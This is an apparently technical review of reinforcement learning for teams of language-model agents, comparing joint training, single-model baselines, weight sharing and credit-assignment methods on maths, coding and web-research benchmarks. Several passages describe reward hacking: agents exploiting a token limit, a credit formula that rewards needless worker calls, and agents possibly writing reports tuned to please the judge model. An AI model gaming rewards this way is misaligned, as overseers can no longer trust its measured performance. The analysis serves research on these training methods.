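SHARP's formula can reward the planner for calling a worker even when this lowers the success rate. The formula averages the credits of the workers that took part, so it is undefined when there are none. Suppose the planner's individual credit is zero in that case, and take $\lambda=1$. Answering directly then earns an average of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Calling the worker earns 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 from the team's result, plus a bonus from successful runs in which the planner would have failed without the worker. If success with the worker is independent of success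 without it, these make up 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of runs and add another 0.16. The total is 0.70, which is more than answering directly earns. The runs in which the worker did harm don't offset this bonus, because negative credits count as zero. In practice, SHARP's teams used fewer tokens after training, so this incentive didn't lead to ever more calls.

C3 can treat "answer now" and "call the worker" as alternatives at the same point. With two samples of each and the success rates above, answering directly gets an advantage of about +0.07 and calling gets −0.07. If all four samples call the worker, C3 has no direct answers to compare them with. If both choices succeed equally often, a reward for correct answers does not favor skipping the call, so the reward also needs a penalty for computation, like the one in Puppeteer.

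Credit for leaving a worker out has to go to the agent that chose to leave it out. The worker wrote nothing, so it has no output that an update could make more or less likely.

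## Joint training compared with training one model alone

A jointly trained team can improve for reasons that have little to do with joint training. Zarov and colleagues report that RL raised their teams' average score on 16 held-out benchmarks from 46.3% after supervised fine-tuning to 51.8% after 200 steps. This gain is relative to the same teams before RL, and ordinary RL on one model might have achieved as much, since a better solver usually makes a better team. In the Plan-Path test, agents trained separately did far worse than agents trained together, but the test covers only one puzzle and one small model.

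Zeng and colleagues address the question more broadly, with 36 team training runs and a single-agent RL baseline for each task and model size.

### Putting the single model into the team

Zeng and colleagues use three workflows:

- In the *generator-evaluator loop*, a generator answers and an evaluator accepts the answer or sends it back with comments. The generator gets up to three attempts at a maths problem and two at a programming problem.
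- In *voting*, three generators answer independently, and an aggregator reads their answers and writes the final one.
- In the *orchestrator-workers* workflow, an orchestrator assigns work to up to three workers, and a synthesizer combines their results.

The 36 training runs cover every combination of three workflows, two subjects (maths and programming), three sizes of Qwen3 model (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters), and either a shared policy or isolated policies. Each training step uses 64 problems with eight rollouts each. Every agent receives the same reward, 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and the method normalises advantages separately for each role, as Feng and colleagues recommend. The agents have no tools, and each output has a limit of 5,120 tokens in maths and 2,048 in programming.

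The baseline is a single model trained alone with the same algorithm and the generator's instructions. Comparing one answer from this model with a whole team's answer would be unfair, because the team makes more calls and can correct itself. Zeng and colleagues therefore also use the trained model in every role of the workflow, including roles it wasn't trained for, such as evaluator. If the jointly trained team scores higher than this *same-structure* baseline, the workflow alone can't explain the difference.

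### Only the loop beats the baseline

The next table gives accuracy on 1,412 maths problems. For trained teams, it shows the best checkpoint from the first 300 steps.

| Workflow | Model size | Untrained | Joint, shared | Joint, isolated | Single-agent RL, same structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 0.6B | 11 | 29.5 | 39.5 | 32.8 |
| Loop | 1.7B | 29 | 50.5 | 57.6 | 48.4 |
| Loop | 4B | 48 | 65.8 | 75.2 | 71.9 |
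| Voting | 0.6B | 10 | 28.3 | 28.5 | 32.1 |
| Voting | 1.7B | 28 | 46.5 | 50.9 | 50.2 |
| Voting | 4B | 52 | 59.4 | 68.1 | 71.0 |
| Orchestrator-workers | 0.6B | 12 | 31.6 | 36.0 | 37.7 |
| Orchestrator-workers | 1.7B | 34 | 52.3 | 55.5 | 58.5 |
| Orchestrator-workers | 4B | 54 | 69.6 | 67.9 | 76.1 |

Joint training improved every workflow, often by 20 points or more, but a model trained alone with RL usually did at least as well in the same workflow. Across both tasks, none of the 24 jointly trained voting and orchestrator-workers runs clearly beat this baseline, and 17 were significantly below it.

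The loop with isolated policies did better, beating the baseline by 6.7, 9.1 and 3.3 points in maths, and by 4.0 and 3.1 points in programming with the two smaller models. With the largest model, it scored 9.0 points below the baseline in programming. Part of that deficit may come from shorter training, since the run stopped after 160 steps and its best checkpoint came from step 140, whereas the baseline's came from step 280. Zeng and colleagues conclude that only isolated policies let the loop exceed the baseline, but in their data the smallest model with a shared policy also beat the baseline in programming, by 1.9 points.

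Differences of a point or two mean little here. With 1,412 problems and one attempt at each, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Each run used only one random seed. Zeng and colleagues also picked the best checkpoint using the same problems they report scores on, and they did not match the runs for compute.

### What the generator and evaluator learn

The 4-billion-parameter generator ran out of tokens in 4% of its first attempts before training and in 60% after training with isolated policies. Of the first attempts it finished, 98% were correct, compared with 83% of finished answers from single-agent RL. The generator had evidently learned to stop early only when it was very likely to be right, and otherwise to use all its tokens and continue in the next attempt. First-attempt accuracy fell from 47% to 40%, while the team's accuracy rose from 48% to 75%.

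The evaluator learned to recognise unfinished work. It rejected all 837 unfinished wrong answers and accepted 543 of the 548 finished correct ones, but it rejected only 1 of the 11 finished wrong answers. Before training, it had rejected 464 of 692 finished wrong answers, though it had also rejected about a fifth of the correct ones. The trained evaluator for the 1.7-billion-parameter model rejected only 2 of 99 finished wrong answers. In the running example, it would probably accept a complete solution ending in the wrong answer 33.

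A model that trains alone is unlikely to learn this division of labour, because an unfinished answer almost always earns it nothing. In the loop, an unfinished first attempt earns full reward if a later attempt succeeds. The two agents have therefore adapted to each other, but much of what they learned is a way around the token limit. Zeng and colleagues tested how much of the gain simpler methods could recover:

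| Method (maths) | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent RL, one answer | 31.4 | 49.9 | 66.6 |
| Single-agent RL, continuing whenever it runs out of tokens | 33.3 | 55.9 | 73.3 |
| Single-agent RL, one answer of up to 10,240 tokens | 33.8 | 57.4 | 74.6 |
| Single-agent RL, one answer of up to 15,360 tokens | 34.6 | 56.4 | 76.3 |
| Single-agent RL, vote over three answers | 36.9 | 57.8 | 74.0 |
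| Loop's generator, continuing whenever it runs out of tokens | 34.3 | 60.4 | 74.9 |
| Complete jointly trained loop | 39.5 | 57.6 | 75.2 |

For the two larger models, one longer answer from single-agent RL closes most or all of the gap with the loop. That answer uses 3,500 to 4,100 tokens per problem, while the loop uses about 7,500 in total. The token limit therefore makes the loop look better than it would if the single model could write longer answers. A similar problem affected the comparison between Kimi K2.5's swarm and a single agent with a limited context.

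The fixed rule in the second and sixth rows uses no evaluator and sends a standard message to continue whenever an attempt is unfinished. With the loop's generator, this rule matches the trained evaluator for the two larger models, within noise. Always running all three attempts also does about as well, at 38.3%, 58.3% and 75.6% for the three model sizes. For the larger models, then, the trained evaluator mainly saves calls by stopping when the answer is finished.

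Applying the same rule to both generators also allows a fair comparison. At 1.7 billion parameters, the generator trained in the loop beats the one trained alone by 4.5 points. This is the clearest evidence that training in the loop made the generator better at completing retried attempts, although it also used about 60% more tokens. Its leads at the other two sizes, 1.1 and 1.6 points, could be chance.

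For the smallest model, however, replacing the evaluator with the rule lowers the score by 5.2 points, because the evaluator had become a second solver. In 344 of the 408 problems that the loop solved after a wrong first attempt, the evaluator stated the correct answer before the generator did.

An evaluator that can use a search engine or run code could give the generator information that it can't produce alone. In that case, a longer answer from the generator would be a weaker substitute for the evaluator, but Zeng and colleagues did not test such teams.

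### Why voters and workers fall behind

The shared team reward is part of the reason. If two voters answer 66 and the third answers 33, the aggregator will probably write 66, and all three voters receive the same reward. In maths, about 25% of rewarded voter outputs and about 36% of rewarded worker outputs were wrong. Voters that ran out of tokens still earned a reward 17% of the time, compared with 0.3% for single-agent RL. On average, the voters' own answers were 9.7 points less accurate than those of the model trained alone for a similar number of steps.

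Zeng and colleagues tested this explanation by retraining the 1.7-billion-parameter voting team and scoring each voter on its own answer. The team's best score rose from 50.9% to 56.0%, above the same-structure baseline of 50.2% but below the 57.8% scored by a simple vote over three answers from the single-agent model.

The trained aggregators added little over a simple vote. At the last checkpoints tested, those for the two smaller models scored within half a point of the vote, while the largest model's aggregator beat it by 3.1 points with isolated policies and 1.2 with a shared policy. The AggLM aggregator had beaten majority voting more clearly, but it had trained on a chosen mix of easy and hard sets of answers. In the voting team, the aggregator trained on whatever sets the voters produced, and following the majority was usually a good strategy.

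The synthesizers learned something similar. With isolated policies and 1.7 billion parameters, 39% of the synthesizer's outputs late in training were little more than an answer. These short outputs matched the workers' most common answer in 536 of the 538 cases where there was one.

### Earlier evidence on sharing weights

Isolated policies reached a higher peak than shared ones in 16 of the 18 matched pairs of runs. This is surprising because sharing weights was standard in earlier multi-agent RL. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the practice to work by Tan in 1993 and describes how later researchers gave the shared network an input identifying the agent it was controlling. In a language-model team, the role's instructions serve the same purpose.

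Sharing weights often helped a great deal in games. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) compares shared and separate weights on StarCraft battles. On the easy map 2s3z, the median win rates were 100.0% with sharing and 99.1% without. On the harder map MMM2, they were 90.6% with sharing and 13.0% without, even though that map includes medical units, which heal others instead of attacking. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) finds higher average returns with sharing in every environment except simple matrix games, with larger gains where rewards are rare and pooled experience matters most.

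But sharing parameters can also fail. Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, used a game in which agents had to reach a landmark of their own colour but could not see that colour. A shared network that received each agent's number did much worse once there were three colours. Enlarging the network as they added colours did not solve the problem, so limited capacity was not the only cause. Updates for one group also interfered with what another had learned.

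To fix this, they grouped agents before RL by how their observations and rewards behaved, and shared weights only within a group. Zeng and colleagues follow a similar principle in giving the three voters a common adapter. *Policy Diagnosis via Measuring Role Diversity in Cooperative Multi-agent RL* (2022) points out a weakness of grouping in advance: agents of the same type may take on different functions during training. This could happen to workers that share an adapter but regularly receive different kinds of subtask.

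### Short outputs can dominate a shared policy

Zeng and colleagues found another cause of slow learning with shared weights. GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each output, so every output counts equally, however long it is. In the 1.7-billion-parameter voting team with a shared policy, the aggregator wrote an average of 163 tokens in maths, while each voter wrote 2,241. Each aggregator token therefore counted almost 14 times as much as a voter token.

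The aggregator writes a quarter of the outputs, so a quarter of the gradient might seem like its natural share. Its actual share was much larger, because the gradients of individual tokens point in different directions and partly cancel when averaged. Averaging over a long output cancels more of them. As a rough model, suppose that all token gradients have the same size and unrelated directions. A role that writes $m$ outputs of length $\ell$ then produces a total gradient proportional to $\sqrt{m/\ell}$. This gives

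$$\frac{\sqrt{1/163}}{\sqrt{1/163}+\sqrt{3/2241}}\approx 0.68,$$

or 68% for the aggregator. Zeng and colleagues measured 76% to 90% at different points in training. Averaging over all tokens together, instead of within each output first, would reduce the figure in the rough model to about 13%.

The aggregator's gradient is just as dominant with isolated policies, but it doesn't affect the voters' weights. The optimiser also scales each update to the recent gradients for those weights, so an isolated voter adapter can still receive full-sized updates. In a shared adapter, the aggregator's larger gradients largely determine both the direction and the scale of the updates.

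To test whether this slowed the voters down, Zeng and colleagues multiplied each output's loss by the ratio of its role's average output length to the overall average. The isolated team had taken 109 steps to reach 90% of the improvement that both designs achieved, while the ordinary shared policy took 281 and the reweighted shared policy took 136. Reweighting also closed 56% of the early accuracy gap between the shared and isolated voters, so the gradient share explains much but not all of the problem.

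In programming, the voters and the aggregator wrote outputs of similar length, and the aggregator's measured share was 15% to 33%. In the older games, each agent usually chose one action at a time, so differences in output length didn't arise.

### Parallel roles can drift

Isolated policies learned faster in maths, but several later got worse. The 4-billion-parameter voting team reached 68.1% at step 100 and fell to 54.9% by step 215. The shared policy was ahead in five of the nine maths pairs at the last step that both runs in a pair had reached.

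The likely cause is that the voters' adapter is updated three times as often as the aggregator's. The optimiser takes one step for every 512 outputs. With 64 problems and eight rollouts of each, the aggregator writes 512 outputs per training step and the three voters write 1,536. Over time, the voters' choice of tokens became much less predictable. In the 1.7-billion-parameter team, the entropy of their token probabilities rose to 12 times its early level, and they hit the token limit more and more often. Accuracy also fell on the training problems, so the decline was not overfitting.

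Zeng and colleagues changed one or more parts of this team's training at a time to find out which were necessary for the decline. The last row is the single-agent baseline.

| Training run (1.7B, maths) | Optimiser steps per training step | Best score | At step | Change by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated policies | 3 for voters | 50.9 | 190 | −10.2 |
| Isolated, each voter scored on its own answer | 3 for voters | 56.0 | 190 | −8.3 |
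| One model alone, with three times as many samples and steps | 3 | 50.2 | 170 | −7.4 |
| Isolated, voters' three steps merged into one | 1 for voters | 60.9 | 470 | −2.0 |
| Shared policy | 4 | 48.6 | 400 | −0.9 |
| Shared policy, reweighted by length | 4 | 49.2 | 190 | −14.5 |
| Ordinary single-agent RL | 1 | 53.9 | 390 | −0.5 |

In the third row, a model with no teammates also declined when it took three steps at a time, so the decline doesn't require teammates that change or a shared reward. The number of steps doesn't fully explain it either, because the ordinary shared policy took four and stayed stable. However, most of that policy's gradient came from the aggregator. When reweighting gave the voters more influence, the shared policy learned faster and then declined too.

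The decline doesn't always ruin the team's accuracy immediately. In the 4-billion-parameter orchestrator-workers team with isolated policies, the share of problems that at least one worker solved fell from 69% to 47% between steps 120 and 180. The team's accuracy fell by only about 6 points, because the synthesizer increasingly solved problems that every worker had got wrong.

Merging the voters' steps delayed the decline past the end of the run and raised the best score by 10 points. This weakens the conclusion that joint training doesn't help voting teams, because the original setup was limiting this team's score. At step 300 the merged team scored 54.2%, 4 points above the same-structure baseline. Its later peak of 60.9% is well above single-agent RL's 53.9%, but the team chooses from three answers and the single model gives one. Voting over three answers added about 8 points for the single-agent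 model at step 290. A similar gain at step 390 would bring that model to about 62%, slightly above the merged team.

The software used can determine whether this problem appears. According to Zeng and colleagues, the code released for AT-GRPO takes more steps for a policy with more outputs, while the code from Feng and colleagues takes a fixed number. Neither group analysed this choice.

### How many examples should a team need?

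Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, approach the comparison mathematically. They study *sample complexity*, the number of training examples that guarantees a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best available expected reward, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For one model, they obtain

$$N_{\text{one}}=O\!\left(\frac{d\log(LB/\varepsilon)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

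Here $d$ is the effective number of trainable parameters, $B$ limits their size, and $L$ measures how strongly a change in them can affect the output.

For a team of $K$ agents, Su and Wu divide the output into $K$ consecutive parts, one for each agent, and assume that the team reward is the average of $K$ separate scores. The subtasks are *independent* if each score depends only on the task and that agent's part. They are *dependent* if a score can also depend on earlier parts. The two bounds are

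$$N_{\text{indep}}=O\!\left(\frac{\max_i d_i\,\log(\gamma/\varepsilon)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

$$N_{\text{dep}}=O\!\left(\frac{\sum_i d_i\log(L_iB_i/\varepsilon)+\log(K/\delta)}{(\varepsilon/K)^2}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is the largest value of $L_iB_i$. Suppose three agents each have a third of the single model's parameters. Leaving aside the smaller terms, the team's bound is a third of the single model's if the subtasks are independent and nine times as large if they are dependent. For dependent subtasks, the team has the advantage only if $K^2\sum_i d_i/d$ is below about 1.

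Real tasks rarely divide perfectly, so Su and Wu also define a misalignment $\alpha$, the largest possible difference between the true reward and the average of the independent scores. The bound becomes

$$N=O\!\left(\frac{\max_i d_i\,\log\!\big(K\gamma/(\varepsilon-2\alpha)\big)+\log(1/\delta)}{(\varepsilon-2\alpha)^2}\right),\qquad \varepsilon>2\alpha.$$

Experiments tested the theory on artificial regression problems and on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. For independent subtasks, each task combined two unrelated maths problems, one for each agent. For dependent subtasks, one agent wrote the reasoning and the other wrote the answer. The team needed fewer examples than the single model when the subtasks were independent and more when they were dependent, which is consistent with the bounds.

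### Where the theory and the workflows part

Some of Su and Wu's assumptions fit Zeng and colleagues' experiments well, since the rewards lie between 0 and 1, outputs have a maximum length, and the problems come from a fixed collection. The additive reward fits poorly because the reward in Zeng and colleagues' workflows depends entirely on the final answer. If the reward were instead an average of three scores between 0 and 1, it could equal 1 only if all three scores did, so a planner would need full marks before the solver had written anything.

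The misalignment can be large when agents vote. Suppose three voters decide the answer by majority, all wrong voters agree, and each voter scores 1 for being right. If one voter is right, the average score is 1/3 but the team gets 0. If two are right, the average is 2/3 and the team gets 1. So $\alpha=1/3$, and the bound applies only when $\varepsilon$ is above 2/3, which is of little use because it guarantees only a result within about 67 percentage points of the best policy.

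In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, isolated policies also lack the assumed savings in parameters, because each role's adapter has the same rank as the single model's. The bound would then be no lower for the team, even for independent subtasks. For the loop, which has two roles, $K^2\sum_i d_i/d$ is $4\times2=8$, which suggests a large disadvantage for the team. Yet the loop did better against single-agent RL than any other workflow.

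The factor $K^2$ also has a weak basis. In their proof, Su and Wu choose the agents' weights one agent at a time, each time maximising the score up to that point. They then assume that the team will be nearly optimal if every agent does nearly as well as possible at its own stage, which is not generally true. Suppose one plan gives the planner 1 and the solver at most 0, while another gives the planner 0.9 and the solver up to 1. Choosing in stages leads to the first plan and an average of 0.5, although the second plan could average 0.95.

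Joint training chooses all the team's weights at once instead of in these stages. Applying Su and Wu's single-model argument to them gives a bound with $\sum_i d_i$ in the numerator and $\varepsilon^2$ in the denominator. This removes the factor $K^2$, apart from a small logarithmic term. These results are all upper bounds, so a higher bound for one method doesn't prove that it needs more examples.

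The bounds also leave out the main difficulties of RL for teams. The proofs assume that the learner knows each policy's exact average reward on every training problem and can find the weights that maximise it. In practice, the learner has only eight noisy rollouts per problem and has to work out which outputs helped.

The theory is a poor guide to sharing weights. Su and Wu argue that sharing can only improve a team's sample complexity, because the shared weights count once and there is less to learn. But Zeng and colleagues' shared policies usually reached lower peak performance despite having fewer weights to train, partly because the aggregator's short answers dominated the updates.

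## Training all agents compared with training only some

A jointly trained team can beat a model trained alone simply because its agents worked together during training. An experiment testing whether every agent has to learn should keep the team, starting weights and training tasks the same and change only which agents receive updates. Few experiments make this comparison, and most of those also change how agents get credit or whether they share weights.

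### Filtering the credit that subagents receive

*From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares training all agents with training only some in a team of language models that does research. The main agent can search the web itself or send out up to 16 subagents. Each subagent investigates one question and returns a report with its evidence. All the agents share one set of weights, and each run receives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The paper's method, LEAD-RL, trains the main agent and subagents on the same runs but filters the subagents' share of the credit.

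During training, a separate language model labels every report as helpful, harmful or neutral. It reads the original question, the correct answer, the subagent's instructions, the report and the text that the subagent's tools returned, but not the team's final answer. A report is helpful if it gives accurate, supported information that advances the search, for example by ruling out a plausible wrong answer. It is harmful if it confidently makes a misleading claim. All other reports are neutral, including correct guesses without evidence. A report also counts as neutral if the judge's confidence in its label is below 0.8.

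With $A$ for the team's group-relative advantage, the gated advantage $\tilde A$ of a subagent is

$$\tilde A=\begin{cases}\min(A,0) & \text{if its report is harmful}\\ A & \text{if its report is neutral}\\ \max(A,0) & \text{if its report is helpful.}\end{cases}$$

A helpful report therefore never gets a negative advantage, and a harmful one never gets a positive advantage. LEAD-RL multiplies each subagent's gated advantage by a weight that falls from 0.4 to 0.2 during training, and divides it by the number of subagents in the run with a nonzero gated advantage. The main agent always gets the full team advantage.

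Suppose four runs of one question earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, so that their advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. One of the successful runs and one of the failed runs each contain a helpful, a neutral and a harmful report. With a weight of 0.4, the reports get these advantages:

| Report | In the successful run | In the failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +0.2 | 0 |
| Neutral | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Harmful | 0 | −0.2 |

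On average, the gate works much like an additional reward, although Wu, Liu and colleagues describe it as a filter. Over these two runs, reports the judge labels helpful average +0.1 and those it labels harmful average −0.1, regardless of their effect on the answers. Errors in the judge's labels therefore limit how good the training can be.

The table compares four versions of the team on BrowseComp. The three RL runs started from the same supervised model and used the same data. Critical steps, as in Kimi K2.5, count only the longest chain of steps that must run in sequence.

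| Training | Accuracy | Critical steps per question | Helpful reports | Harmful reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 72.50% | 403 | 27.1% | 12.9% |
| RL for the main agent only | 70.39% | 422 | 27.4% | 11.2% |
| RL for all agents, shared team credit | 71.00% | 323 | 21.2% | 13.8% |
| RL for all agents, LEAD-RL | 73.49% | 244 | 31.5% | 9.9% |

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so an accuracy near 72% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.8 points if their errors are independent. Because the teams all answered the same questions, the standard error of the difference is probably smaller, about 1.3 points if results on the same question have a correlation of 0.5. The 0.6-point gap between training all agents with shared credit and training only the main agent is well below both estimates. LEAD-RL's 2.5-point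 lead over shared credit is 1.4 to 2 standard errors, which is suggestive but not strong evidence. Its 1-point lead over the supervised model is too small to show that RL improved accuracy. Most of the improvement came from supervised training, before which the original model scored 58.0% in the same team.

The saving in critical steps is much larger. LEAD-RL used 79 fewer steps on average than training with shared credit, and the standard error of that difference would be only about 16 even if the number of steps per question had a standard deviation of 400. The saving isn't explained by LEAD-RL's longer run, which had 60 recorded updates against 34 and 35 for the other two. After 30 updates, the smoothed averages on training questions were already 132 steps for LEAD-RL, 226 for shared credit and 296 for training the main agent alone. Each figure comes from a single training run, so other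 runs could give a different gap.

The report labels are weaker evidence because the model that supplied them in training also judged the finished teams. LEAD-RL's agents may have learned to write reports that this model rates highly.

### Training the subagent as well as the main agent

Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, found a clearer advantage for training both agents. Their main agent and subagent each have their own copy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The main agent can call the subagent any number of times, so the amount of training data for the subagent varies from run to run. Their method, M-GRPO, trains the subagent on the same number of calls from every run. They used 8 in the experiments, chosen so that about 99% of runs make no more calls than that. If a run has three calls, M-GRPO adds five copies chosen at random from those three, and if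 it has ten, M-GRPO drops two at random.

Copies bring each run with fewer than eight calls up to eight, so with eight runs per question, the subagent always trains on 64 recorded calls. This also keeps a frequently called role from taking extra optimiser steps. Such extra steps contributed to the decline of the voting teams that Zeng and colleagues trained. But the copies contain no new information, and in a run with a single call, that call counts eight times.

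Hong and colleagues first trained both agents on simple tasks to learn the required output format, then trained either both agents or only the main agent on harder tasks. Every 25 steps, they tested the teams on GAIA and two other web research benchmarks, averaging three attempts. The team in which both agents continued training stayed ahead on all three benchmarks, and both teams beat a single agent trained with GRPO. They show these results as curves, without a table of final scores, so the size of the lead is unclear.

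The trained subagent also learned from a language model's assessment of its subtask, which the frozen one did not. This assessment had a weight of 0.5 in the subagent's reward, alongside 0.4 for whether the main agent's answer was correct and 0.1 for the format. Hong and colleagues call this balance crucial, because too much weight on the team's result makes the subagent's gradients noisy, and too much on the assessment lets it score well without helping the team. They did not train a subagent on the team's result alone, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of training the subagent from the effect of adding the assessment.

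The main agent could learn some of what the team learned even with a frozen subagent. For example, one question was where people had found a pet fish living in the wild after owners released it. Before training, the main agent didn't mention the release by pet owners in its request to the subagent, and the team answered incorrectly. After training, the main agent included this detail.

*Capability-Aligned Hierarchical Learning for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) also supports training both agents. Its team has a planner and an executor that calls software tools, and freezing either one substantially worsened results on two tool-use benchmarks. The paper suggests that an executor trained under a frozen planner can do worse than a single agent because the planner's instructions may not suit it.

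*Planner Matters!* (2026) reports the opposite for a planner and an actor that carry out tasks on websites and computers:

| Tasks | Only the planner trained | Only the actor trained | Both trained, with shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 68.3% | 48.8% | 48.8% |
| Maps | 58.5% | 58.5% | 58.5% |
| Courses | 38.1% | 31.0% | 42.9% |
| Recipes | 28.9% | 22.2% | 13.3% |

The percentages fit sets of 41, 41, 42 and 45 tasks, which would mean 81 successes out of 169 for training only the planner, 67 for training only the actor, and 68 for training both. The 13-task gap between training only the planner and training both is about 1.4 standard errors. The paper attributes it to role confusion, since the same weights had to learn both long-term planning and precise actions. If that is right, giving each agent its own weights might remove the problem. Hong and colleagues used separate weights,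 which may be one reason they got the opposite result. But LEAD-RL's agents also share weights, and training all of them did no measurable harm compared with training the main agent alone.

### A solver and the program around it

*JoMoHa* (Wu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) trains a less common pair of models, a Solver that carries out a task over many turns and an Engineer that writes a program, called a *harness*, to run around the Solver. The harness can track what the Solver has done and guide it. The Engineer doesn't do any of the task, so training it with a frozen Solver is close to training an external controller. *JoMoHa* trains both models, each with about 9 billion parameters, from the result of the same run. It collects one run per task and uses a separate critic for each model as the baseline.

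The main comparison uses ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks:

| What learns | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Engineer only | 80.5% |
| Solver only, without a harness | 89.5% |
| Solver only, with programs from a frozen Engineer | 90.5% |
| Both, with joint training alone | 88.5% |
| Both, with the full method | 97.0% |

The scores are consistent with a test set of 200 tasks. On that assumption, joint training alone solved 177, the Solver without a harness 179, the Solver with a frozen Engineer 181, and the full method 194. A score near 90% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the first three results are statistically indistinguishable. The full method's lead over joint training alone is more than three standard errors.

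The full method makes four additions to joint training, which Wu, Lan and colleagues also tested one at a time:

| Addition | What it changes | Success rate with this addition only |
|---|---|---|
| Context | each critic also receives the task's identifier, the training version and facts about how its partner is set up | 92.5% |
| Peer weighting | a run counts for more if the partner's current policy is more likely to write what it wrote in that run, and for less if it is less likely | 92.0% |
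| Schedule | every third round updates only the Solver | 92.0% |
| Value normalisation | the critics' targets are scaled separately for each role | 91.5% |

No single addition accounts for most of the gain. The schedule is a form of partial training, since the Engineer's weights stay fixed in a third of the rounds while it still writes new programs.

Swapping programs between checkpoints gives better evidence that the Engineer learned something useful. With the final Solver's weights fixed, the success rate was 91.5% without a harness, 92.5% with a program from the untrained Engineer, and 96.5% with a program from the trained one. Compared with no harness, the trained Engineer's program fixed ten failures and caused no new ones. If the program made no difference, all ten changes would be improvements only about one time in a thousand. The same program also raised the success rate of a Solver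 from a much earlier checkpoint from 90.0% to 95.0%, so its benefit wasn't limited to the final Solver.

Training both models in the wrong way can be far worse than freezing one. When Wu, Lan and colleagues updated the Solver and Engineer in long alternating phases, the success rate first rose from 83.0% to 90.5%, then fell to 78.5%, 48.5% and finally 31.5%. To find the cause, they kept one program fixed and ran it with Solvers from two consecutive stages:

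| Solver | Without a harness | With the fixed program |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 82.5% | 78.5% |
| Later | 48.0% | 31.0% |

With the program, the score fell by 47.5 points. Without it, the score still fell by 34.5 points, so most of the decline came from the Solver itself. The other 13 points were lost because the same program harmed the later Solver more than the earlier one. In one task, the program failed to register that the later Solver had cleaned a sponge, and kept sending it back to find and clean one until the Solver ran out of turns. The earlier Solver completed this task with the same program.

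SAT also trains agents in turns, but it limits how much each agent can change before the next one learns. In the alternating run, each model adapted for a long time to a partner that was about to change. The run's collapse is therefore evidence against long training phases, not against taking turns in general.

### Swapping trained models between roles

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *WideSeek-R1* that joint training is necessary, based on a different kind of experiment. Their system has a lead agent that can only delegate and up to ten subagents that search for information in parallel. One 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fills every role, and all agents in a run get the same advantage. After training, they put the trained model in the lead role only, in the subagents' role only, or in both, and used the original model for any remaining role.

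The team did best with the trained model in both roles. Using it in only one role improved the score for individual facts by a similar amount in either role, but the score for complete rows of the required table improved more when the subagents used it. This shows that the training improved both delegation and searching. It doesn't show that both agents had to learn at the same time, because the experiment varied which roles used the trained weights, not which agents learned. When only the lead agent used the trained weights, it had to work with the original subagents after practising with ones that were improving. A lead agent trained with frozen subagents from the start might have learned to give them simpler tasks.

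Another comparison in the same study suggests that RL did little specifically for teamwork. The table gives the scores for individual facts on WideSearch:

| System | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 20.1 | 28.1 |
| Team | 31.2 | 40.0 |

On WideSearch, RL added 8.0 points to the single agent and 8.8 to the team, so the team's lead was almost as large before training as afterwards. On seven question-answering benchmarks, RL added an average of 8.7 points to the single agent and 7.7 to the team. These similar gains are what one would expect if RL had mainly made the model better at searching.

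*Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes MATPO, in which a planner and its workers share weights and the team's advantage. It also doesn't vary which roles learn. On the 103 text-only questions from GAIA, MATPO scored 42.60%, against 32.16% for a single agent trained with GRPO. The other experiments change what the agents pass to each other. Repeating the user's original question in the worker's prompt improved results substantially, as did having the worker end with a summary. Part of the team's performance therefore depends on good prompts rather than on which agents learn.

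### Whether training fewer agents takes fewer samples

Zhang and colleagues, whose survey is the source of the three strategies, also state that training only some agents is more sample-efficient than training all of them, meaning that it takes fewer team runs to reach the same score. They give no measurements for this claim, and three of their examples, MALT, Optima and ACC-Collab, can't support it because they train every agent in the finished team.

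One plausible argument for the claim is that an agent with frozen teammates doesn't have to unlearn habits that suited their earlier behaviour. But freezing a teammate doesn't make the reward less noisy, because a frozen subagent still writes different reports from one run to the next. So even if sample needs grow roughly in proportion to the number of agents, as the survey claims, that doesn't necessarily mean freezing some of them would help. Joint training also uses each run to improve several agents, whereas partial training gets no update from the frozen agents' outputs.

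Experiments have given conflicting results on which approach learns faster. Hong and colleagues claim that joint training is more sample-efficient, and their jointly trained team was ahead after the same number of steps, though it had the judge's extra information. In the LEAD-RL study, after 30 updates of about 128 runs each, the team with shared credit answered about 55% of its training questions correctly, compared with 50% for the team in which only the main agent learned. However, the team with one learning agent had started lower, and the questions differed between batches. In JoMoHa, the Solver with a frozen Engineer reached 91.5% after 108 rounds, slightly above the 88.5% that joint training alone reached by the end of its run. *Planner Matters!* reports that improvement was steadiest when only the planner learned. The survey's claim may hold for some teams, but these results don't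 support it as a general rule.

### Extra learners or better credit

LEAD-RL and JoMoHa each include a plain version of joint training, so the effect of the extra learner can be separated from the effect of the refinements. The refinements contributed more in both studies. In LEAD-RL, letting the subagents learn from shared credit raised accuracy by 0.6 points, and the gate then added 2.5. In JoMoHa, letting the Engineer learn alongside the Solver lowered the success rate by 2.0 points, and the four additions then raised it by 8.5.

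The two effects still depend on each other. The gate changes only the subagents' advantages, so it would have no effect on a team whose subagents are frozen. Some of LEAD-RL's lead may also come from the lower weight it gives subagents, if the run with shared credit gave them full weight.

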